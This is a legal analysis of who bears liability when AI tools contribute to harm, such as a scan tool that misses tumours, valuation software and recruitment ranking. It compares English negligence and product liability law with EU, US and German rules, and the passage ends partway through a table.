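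The patient would still have to prove that the hospital's fault caused her harm. Of the six patients a year whose disease goes unreported in the earlier illustration, three would have been diagnosed if the hospital had allowed six minutes per scan. Nobody can tell which three, so each patient has a 50% chance of being one of them. A court that required each patient to prove that the fault more likely than not caused her harm would reject all six claims. Silva Urdaneta allows for the doctrine of loss of chance, under which a court can compensate someone for the chance she lost. In this simplified case, each patient might be compensated for half of her loss.

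Some victims would have no one to sue because no one was at fault. Even if the company tested its software properly and disclosed its limits, the hospital checked it on local scans and allowed six minutes for each reading, and the radiologist looked carefully, three patients a year would still go home with undetected disease at the assumed rates. Before hospitals used AI, a patient whose careful doctor missed a faint tumour had no claim for negligence either, so Silva Urdaneta's proposal doesn't create this problem. But the hospital and the company now know roughly how many such patients to expect each year, and both benefit from the software. That is an argument for compensating these patients without proof of fault.

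Divided control could leave other patients without compensation even though someone was at fault. Suppose the hospital replaced its scanners, the company's instructions were vague about which scanners the software suited, and the radiologist noticed some odd results but didn't report them. To show whose failure mattered, the patient would need the hospital's purchasing records, the company's test results and the software's logs, all of which are held by the parties she might sue. Silva Urdaneta treats traceability as a source of evidence, not a fifth condition of control, but for this patient it may determine whether she can bring a claim. Even if the records show that the company was at fault, it may be insolvent or based abroad, as Phillips warns.

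## What professionals and their organisations owe to people outside the contract

In England, the patient in the scan example would probably sue the hospital for negligence, since she has no contract with the hospital or the radiologist. Negligence is part of tort law, which covers wrongs that don't depend on an agreement between the parties. To get compensation, she would have to prove that someone who owed her reasonable care failed to take it and that this failure harmed her, so a wrong diagnosis alone would not be enough.

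### The steps of a negligence claim

A claimant starts by showing that the defendant owed her a duty of care, which a patient can easily do. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a radiologist who reads a scan owes the patient a duty whether or not she uses software.

The standard of care is the care that a reasonably competent person would take in the same work, and inexperience doesn't lower it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces the test for professionals to two cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctors neither gave him relaxant drugs nor held him down. Medical practice varied on both precautions, and the court found no negligence because a responsible body of doctors accepted what the hospital had done. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court,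 specified that such a professional opinion must have a logical basis.

Suppose most radiologists who use the scan tool only glance at unflagged scans. If one of them missed a tumour, *Bolam* would help their defence, but under *Bolitho* a court could still ask why they thought glancing was safe. The radiologist would struggle to answer if nobody had measured how often a glance catches tumours that the tool missed.

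The court decides whether there was a breach by comparing what the defendant did with the standard of care. It considers how likely and how serious the harm was, how much the precautions would have cost and how useful the activity was. A wrong report is not a breach in itself, because competent radiologists sometimes miss disease.

To establish causation, the claimant must usually show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. A radiologist who never opened an image did not cause the delay in diagnosis if no competent reader could have seen the disease on it. The claimant must prove both breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not.

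The general kind of harm must also have been foreseeable, or it is too remote. Late treatment is a foreseeable result of missing a disease, even if nobody could have predicted that the software would fail on this image. A careless hospital would also struggle to argue that the software's independent behaviour broke the link between the hospital's conduct and the harm. The barrister Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares AI with a child, whose limited autonomy usually doesn't break that link.

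### When the loss is only financial

A driver owes a duty of care to pedestrians he has never met. Courts are more reluctant to impose such a duty when carelessness causes only financial loss, because a wrong figure can affect many more people than a car accident. One property valuation may reach the lender, the buyer, later buyers and investors in the mortgage, and the valuer can't know how much each of them will risk by relying on it.

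In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency relied on a favourable credit reference from a client's bank and lost money when the client failed. The House of Lords accepted that someone who gives information or advice can owe a duty of care without a contract if they assume responsibility for it and the recipient reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost the case because the bank had stated that it gave the reference "without responsibility".

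*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) shows the limits of such a duty. An investor bought shares in a company, took it over and complained that the audited accounts had overstated its profits. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the investor no duty, because the purpose of their report was to help the shareholders as a group supervise the directors, not to help people decide whether to buy shares. An adviser is more likely to owe a duty if he knows that a particular person will receive his statement and rely on it for a particular decision.

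These cases give little help to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects because of a bad ranking. She has lost a chance of income, and the recruiter never undertook to advise her or protect her interests. A benefits claimant has a further difficulty, because legislation that gives a public body a task doesn't by itself create a duty of care to each person affected. Both will usually do better under discrimination or data protection law.

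### The house buyer and the lender's surveyor

A house buyer can be in a stronger position. isurv's *Smith v Eric S Bush* describes how, in 1980, a building society asked a firm of valuers to inspect a modest house that a buyer wanted to purchase for £18,000. The valuers failed to discover that someone had removed the chimney breasts and left the chimneys without support. The buyer, who was borrowing about a fifth of the price, saw a copy of their report but had no contract with them.

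In *Smith v Eric S Bush*, the House of Lords held that a valuer owes the buyer a duty of care if he knows that she will probably rely on his valuation. A disclaimer had protected the bank in *Hedley Byrne*, but the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 had since made such disclaimers effective only if they were reasonable, and the judges found that the valuation firm's was not. In assessing reasonableness, Lord Griffiths considered that the buyer had little bargaining power, that many people buying modest homes would struggle to afford a second survey, and that valuers could insure themselves. For notices to consumers, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 now uses a test of fairness instead of reasonableness.

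Lord Griffiths left open whether the ruling should cover very expensive houses and commercial property, and in *Scullion v Bank of Scotland* (2011) the Court of Appeal refused to extend the duty to a man who had bought a flat to let. The buyer also has to prove that the valuer was careless. In a case reported by Estates Gazette, a young couple relied on the lender's valuation instead of commissioning a structural survey, and lost because the judge found that the valuers had inspected the house with great care.

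Suppose a surveyor visits the house in *Smith v Bush*, sees that the chimney breasts are missing and signs a figure from valuation software without checking what holds the chimneys up. The software makes little difference, because she adopts the figure as her own statement by signing it, and she failed to make a check that a competent surveyor would have made.

The buyer's claim is less certain if the surveyor signs the figure without visiting the house. Lord Griffiths, in a passage quoted by Murrells, held valuers responsible only for defects "observable by a careful visual examination", and software that works from past sales does not examine the house. The buyer would have to argue that no competent surveyor would have valued this house without seeing it. Whether that is true depends on what the profession accepts for the type of loan. If the report states plainly that nobody visited the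 house, the buyer also has less reason to rely on it for the state of the chimneys. Disclosure may therefore weaken the buyer's claim, but it also warns her in time to pay for her own survey.

If the lender accepts the software's figure without involving a surveyor, the buyer may never see a valuation, and no professional has assumed responsibility towards her. A lender that automates its valuations therefore removes someone who might have noticed the chimneys and whom the buyer could have sued.

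### The taskforce's Legal Statement

English courts have decided few cases about AI, so lawyers must infer how these rules apply to it. The taskforce's Legal Statement of July 2026 is the most detailed attempt. It covers unintentional harm. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported its drafting, notes that it leaves out data protection and public authorities' use of AI. It therefore won't help the benefits claimant much.

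The statement is not binding, and the law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the taskforce tells readers not to rely on it for any particular circumstances. But Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it and find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

The taskforce leaves the standard of care for professionals unchanged. Reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific" (quoted in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). A court would hear experts on how competent members of the profession use such a tool and would consider any guidance from professional bodies. The RICS standard is therefore useful to a house buyer, because a surveyor who ignored its rules on testing and written reasons would find it hard to show that she had acted competently.

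A professional can be negligent by choosing an unsuitable tool, not investigating or testing it, or not understanding it well enough. The taskforce also considers that a professional who fails to oversee a tool's outputs is likely to be negligent. Mandagere explains that this can mean failing to review a particular output or failing to identify and address the risk of errors or bias in the system. A hospital that has every scan checked but never compares its reports with later diagnoses could therefore still be at fault.

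A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is effective at finding tumours. Under *Bolitho*, a court could ask whether she had a logical reason for not using it.

Berz accepts that doctors could have a duty to use an AI tool, but she would make that duty much harder to establish. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor on a particular patient, and its average results may hide poor results for minorities. She would therefore not expect a doctor to use a tool unless regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and its makers have disclosed enough about its scope, data and limits. A doctor who still declined to use it would have to give a reason based on evidence, such as a mismatch between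 the tool and the doctor's patients.

Endorsement and disclosure are sensible conditions, because they protect doctors from having to assess software themselves. Berz goes further, arguing that doctors can't be expected to follow a recommendation unless they can also understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made it. But doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Berz replies that the approval of AI products gives no comparable assurance. That is fair for most products, but a tool with evidence as good as the MASAI trial's might deserve the same trust as a drug.

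The taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for software, because software is not a legal person and can't commit a tort. An employer is vicariously liable when its employee commits a tort at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A hospital therefore pays if its radiologist carelessly follows an AI tool, but vicarious liability doesn't make it pay merely because the tool was wrong.

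### If the radiologist never looked

The damages the patient can recover depend on why her radiologist missed the disease. Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, a careful radiologist finds seven of the ten cases the tool misses each year if she has six minutes per scan, and four if she has 90 seconds.

Suppose the hospital allowed six minutes, but the radiologist signed the report without opening the scan. No responsible body of radiologists would defend that, so the breach is clear. A careful radiologist would have found seven of the ten, which suggests this patient's disease would probably have been among them. Judges are reluctant to decide an individual case on group statistics alone, as Berz explains, so independent radiologists would also examine the scan. If they agree that the disease was visible, the patient receives full compensation, without a 30% deduction for the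 remaining doubt. The hospital pays as the radiologist's employer.

The argument becomes harder if the hospital allowed only 90 seconds and the radiologist never opened the image. She can say that she would probably have missed the disease even if she had spent the 90 seconds reading carefully. The hospital can say that more time would have made no difference because she didn't look. Both are right, so under the ordinary test of causation neither breach caused the harm. Yet the patient would probably have been diagnosed if both had done their jobs.

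In some situations of this kind, English courts apply a principle called material contribution to damage, which the taskforce added to its final statement. According to Mandagere, it applies where several wrongdoers contributed to damage that would not have happened without their combined conduct. The claimant then needs to prove only that a defendant's breach materially contributed to the damage. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. An NHS patient may not need it, because the hospital is liable for its own breach and for its employee's. It would matter more if an outside company had supplied the radiologist and each organisation blamed the other.

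### If the hospital allowed 90 seconds

Suppose the radiologist used her 90 seconds as well as anyone could. The standard of care depends on the situation, so she may not have been negligent, unless a competent radiologist would have refused to work that way. If she was not negligent, the claim concerns the hospital's own decision.

The hospital's records may be the best evidence of breach. They would show that the hospital considered six minutes necessary before it bought the tool, and that it cut the time without testing whether radiologists would miss more disease. The hospital can reply that money is limited and that courts consider the cost of precautions. That reply is stronger if the hospital used the 750 hours it saved for other patients who urgently needed a radiologist, and weaker if it only reduced the budget.

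Even if the hospital was at fault, the patient's claim may fail on causation. She must prove a chance of more than 50% that six minutes would have saved her, and the chance calculated earlier was only 50%. English law doesn't usually compensate patients for a lost chance of a better medical outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a man's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

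Material contribution doesn't solve this problem, since only the hospital was at fault and the doubt is whether its fault made any difference to this patient. In *Fairchild* (2002), a case about asbestos, the House of Lords allowed claimants to recover damages by proving that an employer had materially increased their risk of disease. The taskforce suggests that a court might relax the causation test in a similar way because AI is opaque. But Berz notes that the Supreme Court has since treated *Fairchild* as a narrow exception. The uncertainty in this patient's case is also about what a human reader would have seen in six minutes, which has nothing to do with the software's opacity.

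The patient therefore has a stronger claim against a radiologist who did no work than against a hospital that made careful work impossible, which is an uncomfortable result.

### If the radiologist looked with care

Finally, suppose the hospital tested the tool properly and allowed six minutes, and the radiologist examined the scan carefully and agreed it looked healthy. Clyde & Co expects the defendant to argue that relying on the tool was reasonable, so there was no breach and the claim fails. If competent radiologists could have read the image the same way, the argument should succeed.

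Berz discusses a similar case, in which software doesn't flag a brain tumour and the doctor doesn't investigate further. If NICE recommends the tool, Berz thinks the doctor has acted reasonably on the face of it. The doctor can lose that protection by using the tool on patients it wasn't designed for, ignoring a warning in the manual or overlooking symptoms that pointed to a tumour. A radiologist who had read about unexplained weight loss in the patient's notes might therefore have had to recommend another test.

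Without such a warning sign, the patient can't recover damages from the radiologist. She also can't hold the hospital vicariously liable, because its employee committed no tort. Her remaining options are a claim against the software company and a claim based on a duty that the hospital owes her directly.

### Whether the hospital's non-delegable duty fills the gap

Some duties remain with an organisation even when it pays someone else to do the work. The leading modern case, the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a pupil who suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson. An independent contractor had provided the lesson, so the council was not vicariously liable as an employer. But the court held that the council could owe her a duty of its own. Clyde & Co's *Local Authority* (2013) describes this as a duty to ensure that whoever carries out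 the function takes reasonable care. Lord Sumption based the rule partly on older hospital cases, and it typically protects patients, among others.

The taskforce applies this to a hospital trust that uses a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. The trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has undertaken to provide. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

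This helps the patient if the developer was careless, for example if it knew that the software performed badly on her hospital's scanners and told nobody. She could sue the hospital and leave it to pursue the developer. The hospital might object that the software is equipment and that it delegated nothing to the developer. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a metal tool that its manufacturer had made carelessly injured a worker. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have discovered the defect. Parliament reversed that rule ten years later, but only for employees.

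A court would therefore have to decide whether the scan tool is more like a swimming teacher or a piece of workshop equipment. The taskforce's view is more convincing if the software does work a doctor would otherwise do, such as deciding which scans need a close look, than if it only marks images that a radiologist reads in full anyway.

The non-delegable duty is less likely to help the patient if nobody was careless. One of Lord Sumption's conditions is that the third party was negligent in performing the function it took over. The software company may have built and tested its product well and accurately disclosed that it finds about 90% of disease. The summaries by A&O Shearman and Mishcon de Reya suggest that the patient need not prove that the hospital was negligent, but they don't establish that she can win if nobody was. A miss within the disclosed error rate may not count as a "fault".

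On the orthodox view, the duty protects patients harmed by hidden carelessness in the supply chain, but not the three a year whose disease careful people and a well-made tool both miss. A court could extend the duty to them, but it would be hard to explain why a patient gets nothing when a careful doctor misses a tumour without software. Berz suggests that Parliament could instead create no-fault compensation schemes for defined areas of medicine. Such a scheme could treat patients alike whether or not their doctors used software.

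### The United States and Germany

Under American malpractice law, liability also depends on whether the doctor departed from an accepted standard, and patients usually need expert witnesses to prove it. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management*, a guide for the general public, says it is generally accepted that professionals remain responsible for errors that AI introduces into their work. That is too broad if it means that doctors are liable for every wrong output. A careful radiologist who reasonably agreed with the tool has a good defence in the US too, although a jury may decide whether she was careful.

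American and English law differ on who pays and for what. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, so the hospital isn't automatically liable for them. But courts in many states hold it liable if the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for it. State laws also differ on compensation for a lost chance of survival, which Massachusetts has allowed since *Matsuyama v Birnbaum* (2008). A court there might award the patient in the 90-second hospital example about half of her loss, whereas an English court would probably award nothing without better evidence.

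In Germany, a patient would normally have a contract, because the Civil Code treats medical treatment as contractual even when public insurance pays for it. The hospital is responsible under that contract for the staff it uses. The patient can also sue in tort for injury to her health. Berz adds that section 823(2) of the Code allows damages when someone breaks a law meant to protect people like the claimant. Once a hospital's duties under the AI Act apply, it might be liable on this basis for breaking them, if the breach caused the harm and the courts regard those duties as protecting patients.

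German law helps patients most with the burden of proof. Under section 630h of the Code, a court presumes that a gross treatment error caused an injury if the error was of a kind that could have caused it. Signing a report without opening the scan would probably count as a gross error, and the hospital would then have to prove that a proper reading would also have missed the disease. If a court also regarded the 90-second limit as a gross error, the hospital would have to prove that the limit did not cause the injury. With the odds of causation at 50%, it would probably fail and have to pay full damages.

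The same section presumes an error if the harm came from a risk the hospital could fully control, such as faulty equipment. This probably does not cover a missed tumour, because no hospital can reduce a diagnostic tool's error rate to zero. The careful radiologist's patient may therefore go without compensation in Germany as well.

### What records of oversight could prove

The patient may not know at first which of these three accounts is true. The signed report would be the same in each case, so she needs other records to tell them apart.

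| Record | What it can help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How long the image was open | That the radiologist never looked, or had too little time | Whether she was searching the image while it was open |
| Her own finding, saved before the tool's output appeared | That she formed an independent opinion | Whether that opinion was competent |
| The tool's score, the cut-off and the software version | Whether the output was a borderline case | What she would have done if the screen had shown the score |
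| Staffing plans and complaints about time | That managers knew the readings were rushed | Whether more time would have revealed this tumour |
| Local tests, training and warnings | What the hospital and the radiologist knew about the tool's weaknesses | Whether she remembered the warnings that day |

These records can also protect a defendant. A radiologist who saved her own finding first and kept the image open for six minutes has good evidence that she didn't just follow the software, much better evidence than a ticked box labelled "AI output reviewed".

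Missing records may count against whoever should have kept them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise its workers were exposed to. The Court of Appeal judged the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's critically, because the employer's breach had made the facts hard to prove. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would consider the same approach if a developer should have recorded a system's inputs, or a professional her decision about an output's reliability, and did not. The surveyors' rules require that decision to be in writing for outputs with a material impact. If a surveyor has not written it down, a house buyer could ask a court to draw conclusions from the missing record.

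However, a gap in the evidence doesn't always help the claimant. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw the conclusion the claimant wanted from a missing call log, because nobody had been obliged to keep it. Similarly, if a hospital was never obliged to log how long its radiologists look at scans, the lack of a log might not count against it in court. Berz also argues that a wrong output is not evidence of negligence by itself, since even well-tested systems make mistakes.

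Experts can sometimes fill the gap with an experiment, which the taskforce encourages. If the hospital still has the patient's scan, they could mix it with others and ask radiologists to read them all without knowing which one is in dispute. Some radiologists would get six minutes per scan and others 90 seconds. If most of the first group found the disease and most of the second missed it, the patient would have evidence about her own scan, and her claim against the hospital would no longer depend on a 50% average.

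## Claims against the company that made the tool

An experiment like that could help the patient's case against the hospital. But if the hospital allowed six minutes per scan and the radiologist read the patient's scan carefully, the software company may be the only party left to sue. The patient has no contract with the company, so her two possible claims are negligence and product liability. To win a negligence claim, she must prove that the company was careless. Product liability doesn't require proof of fault, but she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her.

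The patient has to show either that the tool should have done better on her scan or that the company should have told the hospital something it didn't. The tool's miss alone doesn't prove either, because even excellent software misses some cases.

### Negligence by the developer

In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill because her bottle of ginger beer contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with the seller or the manufacturer. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to the person who consumes its product.

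The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks developers of narrow applications, such as a tool for reading scans, could owe a similar duty. According to A&O Shearman's summary of the Legal Statement, the developer may owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. The condition about detection matters most here, because a radiologist can often dismiss a false flag by looking at the marked area, but nothing draws her attention to a tumour the tool has missed. The company therefore has less excuse for relying on her to catch missed tumours than to catch false flags.

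The developer of a general-purpose "foundation" model is unlikely to owe such a duty for uses that it couldn't foresee or that others hadn't tested enough. Suppose a clinic pastes scan reports into a general chatbot and asks which patients need a follow-up. The chatbot's developer may never have considered that use. But if it had advertised the model to radiology departments, it could hardly claim that the use was unforeseeable, even if the model has many other uses.

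The taskforce also links liability to autonomy. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. Much depends on how closely someone supervised the system, or should have. A provider of decision support therefore has a legal reason to stress that a professional makes the decision. But if radiologists routinely clear unflagged scans at a glance, the tool is more autonomous in practice than its label suggests, and a provider that knows this has a weaker case for being treated as a mere adviser.

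Software updates can also increase a developer's exposure to claims. The taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has already issued updates to address risks of harm. A&O Shearman acknowledges that this could discourage helpful updates, but says that withholding one could itself be careless and would make claims more likely. If the scan tool's developer corrected a problem with one make of scanner last year, it would struggle to argue that the next such problem was not its responsibility.

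These duties mostly concern physical harm. A house buyer who overpaid because of a software valuation has lost only money, so she would have to show that the software company assumed responsibility towards her. The taskforce doubts that a developer makes a statement to a chatbot's users merely because the chatbot produces one. The buyer's connection to the software company is more remote than a chatbot user's connection to the developer, because she sees only the surveyor's report.

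### Why software may not be a product in the UK

Product liability in Great Britain comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", as quoted in Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). The Act's definition of goods mentions substances, growing crops, ships, aircraft and vehicles. Parliament was thinking of things people can touch, and a program that a hospital downloads or uses over the internet fits the definition badly.

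The taskforce concludes that the Act will generally apply to AI only when it forms part of a physical product. A patient whose tumour is missed because of a defect in detection software can therefore use the Act if a manufacturer built the software into a scanner, but probably can't if the hospital downloaded the same program.

The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, set out to consider whether the definition of a product should cover intangible software (*Product Liability Terms of Reference*, 2025). On 8 October 2026, it provisionally proposed that software and AI systems should count as products however they are supplied (Law Commission, *Product liability* page).

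The commission also proposes a more detailed test of whether a product is defective. Under current law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* lists seven principles for the proposed test, and a claimant would need to satisfy only one. For example, a product would be defective if its supplier gave too little warning of an avoidable risk, or could reasonably have reduced the risk without losing the product's benefits. Mondaq doubts that the principles would change the outcome in most cases about medicines and medical devices, which regulators have already reviewed. That may be right for a device that a regulator has studied closely, but a review can't cover a weakness that the company didn't reveal.

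If a claimant has exceptional difficulty proving a defect, the company could either accept the alleged defect and pay damages that start at 50% of the loss and can be adjusted, or contest it and take on the burden of disproving it. Leaving legal costs aside, a company that expects to lose more than half of such disputes would save money by accepting. A patient with a strong case might then receive only half her loss, though that is better than receiving nothing for lack of evidence.

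According to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026), the presumption of defect would apply only if the company had information that the claimant lacked and it was fair to make the company disprove the defect. The commission invites views on a presumption of causation but does not propose one, so the patient would still have to show that a tool without the defect would probably have led to her diagnosis.

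Phillips cautions against using strict liability to put all the blame on the manufacturer, but strict liability doesn't prevent a patient from also suing a careless hospital. It also means she doesn't have to reconstruct the company's decisions before she can recover compensation.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year. The government would then decide whether to legislate.

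### The EU's new directive

The EU has already classed software as a product in Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers software whether a customer installs it or uses it as a cloud service. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information alone is not a product, so the publisher of an electronic medical textbook isn't liable under the directive for a wrong sentence in it.

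The directive also extends the manufacturer's responsibility beyond the sale. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product should count as within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates. If an update makes the scan tool miss more disease, the company can't avoid liability by proving that the original version was sound.

A patient who sues must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. In the scan example, that evidence could include the tool's test results for each make of scanner.

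The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce, if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm.

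Another rule is meant for complicated technology. If the claimant would face excessive difficulty proving her case despite the disclosure of evidence, but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever of them she can't fully prove. The company can rebut all these presumptions. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), Finland and Sweden have made this rule easier for claimants to use by dropping the word "excessive".

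Under the directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property and data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. The patient can claim earnings lost because of her illness, but the directive doesn't cover financial loss unconnected to such damage, or discrimination by itself. It therefore offers little to the rejected job applicant or the claimant who loses a benefit.

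The house buyer is a harder case. The directive doesn't help her if she merely paid too much. In *Smith v Eric S Bush*, the unsupported chimneys eventually fell through the roof. The directive would cover a buyer's injuries from such a collapse, but she would still have to argue that people expect valuation software to protect them from falling chimneys. People seem unlikely to expect that unless the maker sold the software as a way of finding structural faults.

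| | UK Act of 1987 | Law Commission's proposals | EU directive of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone software is a product | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Presumption of defect | No | In limited cases | In several situations |
| Presumption of causation | No | Not proposed | Yes |
| Financial loss alone | No | Not proposed | No |
| Status | In force since 1988 | Final report due in late 2027 | Transposition due by 9 December 2026 |

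The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, but member states must first write it into national law. About two months before that date, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

Germany published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities. If a third party refuses, however, the court won't presume the product was defective. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had not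 published a draft law by 4 December, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but had reported no significant progress by September.

These delays matter because a person can't normally enforce a directive against a private company until her country has written it into national law. Her national court must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as it can, but it can't rewrite that law. Products already on the market stay under the old rules anyway. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new rules will run side by side for about ten years.

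### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in claims about damage caused by an AI system. A court could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Once a claimant had proved a relevant fault, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

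The main advantage of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive was that it wasn't limited to injury and property damage. A job applicant could have used it wherever national law already compensated her kind of loss, so its withdrawal leaves a gap that the Product Liability Directive doesn't fill.

The gap is smaller than it appears for decision-support tools, because the proposal's preamble said its rules didn't need to cover cases in which a person assessed the AI's advice and then caused the harm by acting or failing to act. The Commission reasoned that a claimant could trace such harm to the person's conduct. A company would have cited that passage whenever a radiologist had signed the report. The Commission's reasoning is weak when the software didn't flag a scan, because knowing that the radiologist missed a tumour doesn't show how far the software influenced her.

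### American law

American claimants also face the question of whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation that developed the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that New Jersey judges use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A man released under that system had allegedly killed her son a few days after his release. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law because the foundation didn't distribute it commercially, it was neither tangible nor comparable to tangible property, and product liability doesn't normally cover information and recommendations.

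The decision is non-precedential, so it doesn't bind later courts. The scan tool also differs because it is sold commercially. But its output is information too, and a company could rely on that part of the reasoning.

In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (May 2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction. Under it, a claim about the scan tool's cut-off or the score missing from the screen would be more likely to proceed than a claim that "no flag" was bad advice.

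If the software counts as a product, the learned-intermediary doctrine may protect the company. The doctrine lets the maker of a prescription drug, or of a medical device used by doctors, meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. This fits a known side effect of a drug better than it fits a missed tumour, because the doctor can't weigh a risk on a scan that looks the same to her as thousands of healthy ones.

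The doctrine does not protect the company if its warning to the doctor was inadequate, but the patient usually has to prove that a better warning would have changed what happened. In *Himes v Somatics* (2024), a case about an electroconvulsive therapy device, the California Supreme Court eased this requirement. A patient can meet it by showing that her doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. This helps less with a scan, because few people would refuse one over imperfect software.

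Federal law blocks many state-law claims about devices that have gone through the FDA's full approval process. It less often blocks claims about devices cleared through the shorter process for products that resemble existing ones, which most AI imaging software has used. Even so, AJMC (2026) describes software vendors' legal risk as limited and uneven, because malpractice law generally makes the physician liable.

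The job applicant may do better under discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that employers using Workday's recruitment software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He said one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024, a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as he alleged, they had delegated to it the traditional work of rejecting candidates. The judge distinguished this from software that merely applies an employer's own criteria.

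In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. These rulings concerned whether the claims could go forward, not whether the software had discriminated. Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions. The agency theory is strongest when customers in practice leave those decisions to the software, because a recruiter who reads every application has delegated much less.

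### When the professional's check protects the company

Companies in all these systems can argue that a professional was supposed to catch the error. The scan tool's provider would say that it sold an aid for radiologists, that its manual required them to read every image, and that a proper reading would have found the disease. On this view, the radiologist's failure replaced the software's as the legal cause of the harm.

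English courts have long dealt with a similar argument about goods. In *Donoghue*, Lord Atkin limited the manufacturer's duty to products that reach the consumer with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". The ginger beer bottle was opaque, so nobody could have seen the snail. Later courts asked whether the manufacturer could reasonably expect someone to examine the product in a way that would reveal the defect. A right to inspect doesn't relieve the manufacturer of liability on its own, and neither does an inspection that would miss the defect.

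A manufacturer can escape liability if the employer knew about the defect. In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), a badly hardened chisel injured a worker after his employer had learned it was dangerous and left it in use. The court held that this relieved the manufacturer of liability. Ordinary carelessness by someone else doesn't necessarily relieve the original wrongdoer. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an employee injured at work later lost her leg because a doctor had negligently advised amputation. The Court of Appeal held that the employer's negligence was still a cause of the amputation, and that only grossly negligent treatment would have changed this.

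These cases suggest how a court might treat different failures by the radiologist, assuming that the software was defective or its maker careless.

| What happened at the check | Likely effect on the claim against the company |
|---|---|
| She read carefully, but the disease was too hard to see | The chain is intact, because the check could not have revealed the error |
| She glanced at the scan, as many users of the tool do | The chain is probably intact, because the company could foresee this |
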